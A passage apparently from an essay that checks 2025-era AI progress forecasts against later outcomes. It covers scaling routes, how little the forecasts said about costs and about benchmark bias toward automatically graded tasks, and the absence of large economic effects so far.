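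The record supports the optimists' premise that models still had plenty of room to improve. In March 2025, Todd predicted that pre-training, RL, longer thinking and the software around agents would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Reasoning training, in particular, kept producing gains after its first jump over these two years.

The forecasts give little evidence on the premise that the routes are cheap, because nearly all of them were about results rather than costs. Ord's argument that RL becomes expensive once it rivals pre-training is compatible with every row of the table. The forecasts also give little evidence on whether gains spread beyond mathematics and code, because forecasters need questions with clear answers and so tend to choose benchmarks that a program can mark.

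Sceptics did better on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This may be because organisations change more slowly than models do, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, or because models still can't do enough of the work to an employer's standard.
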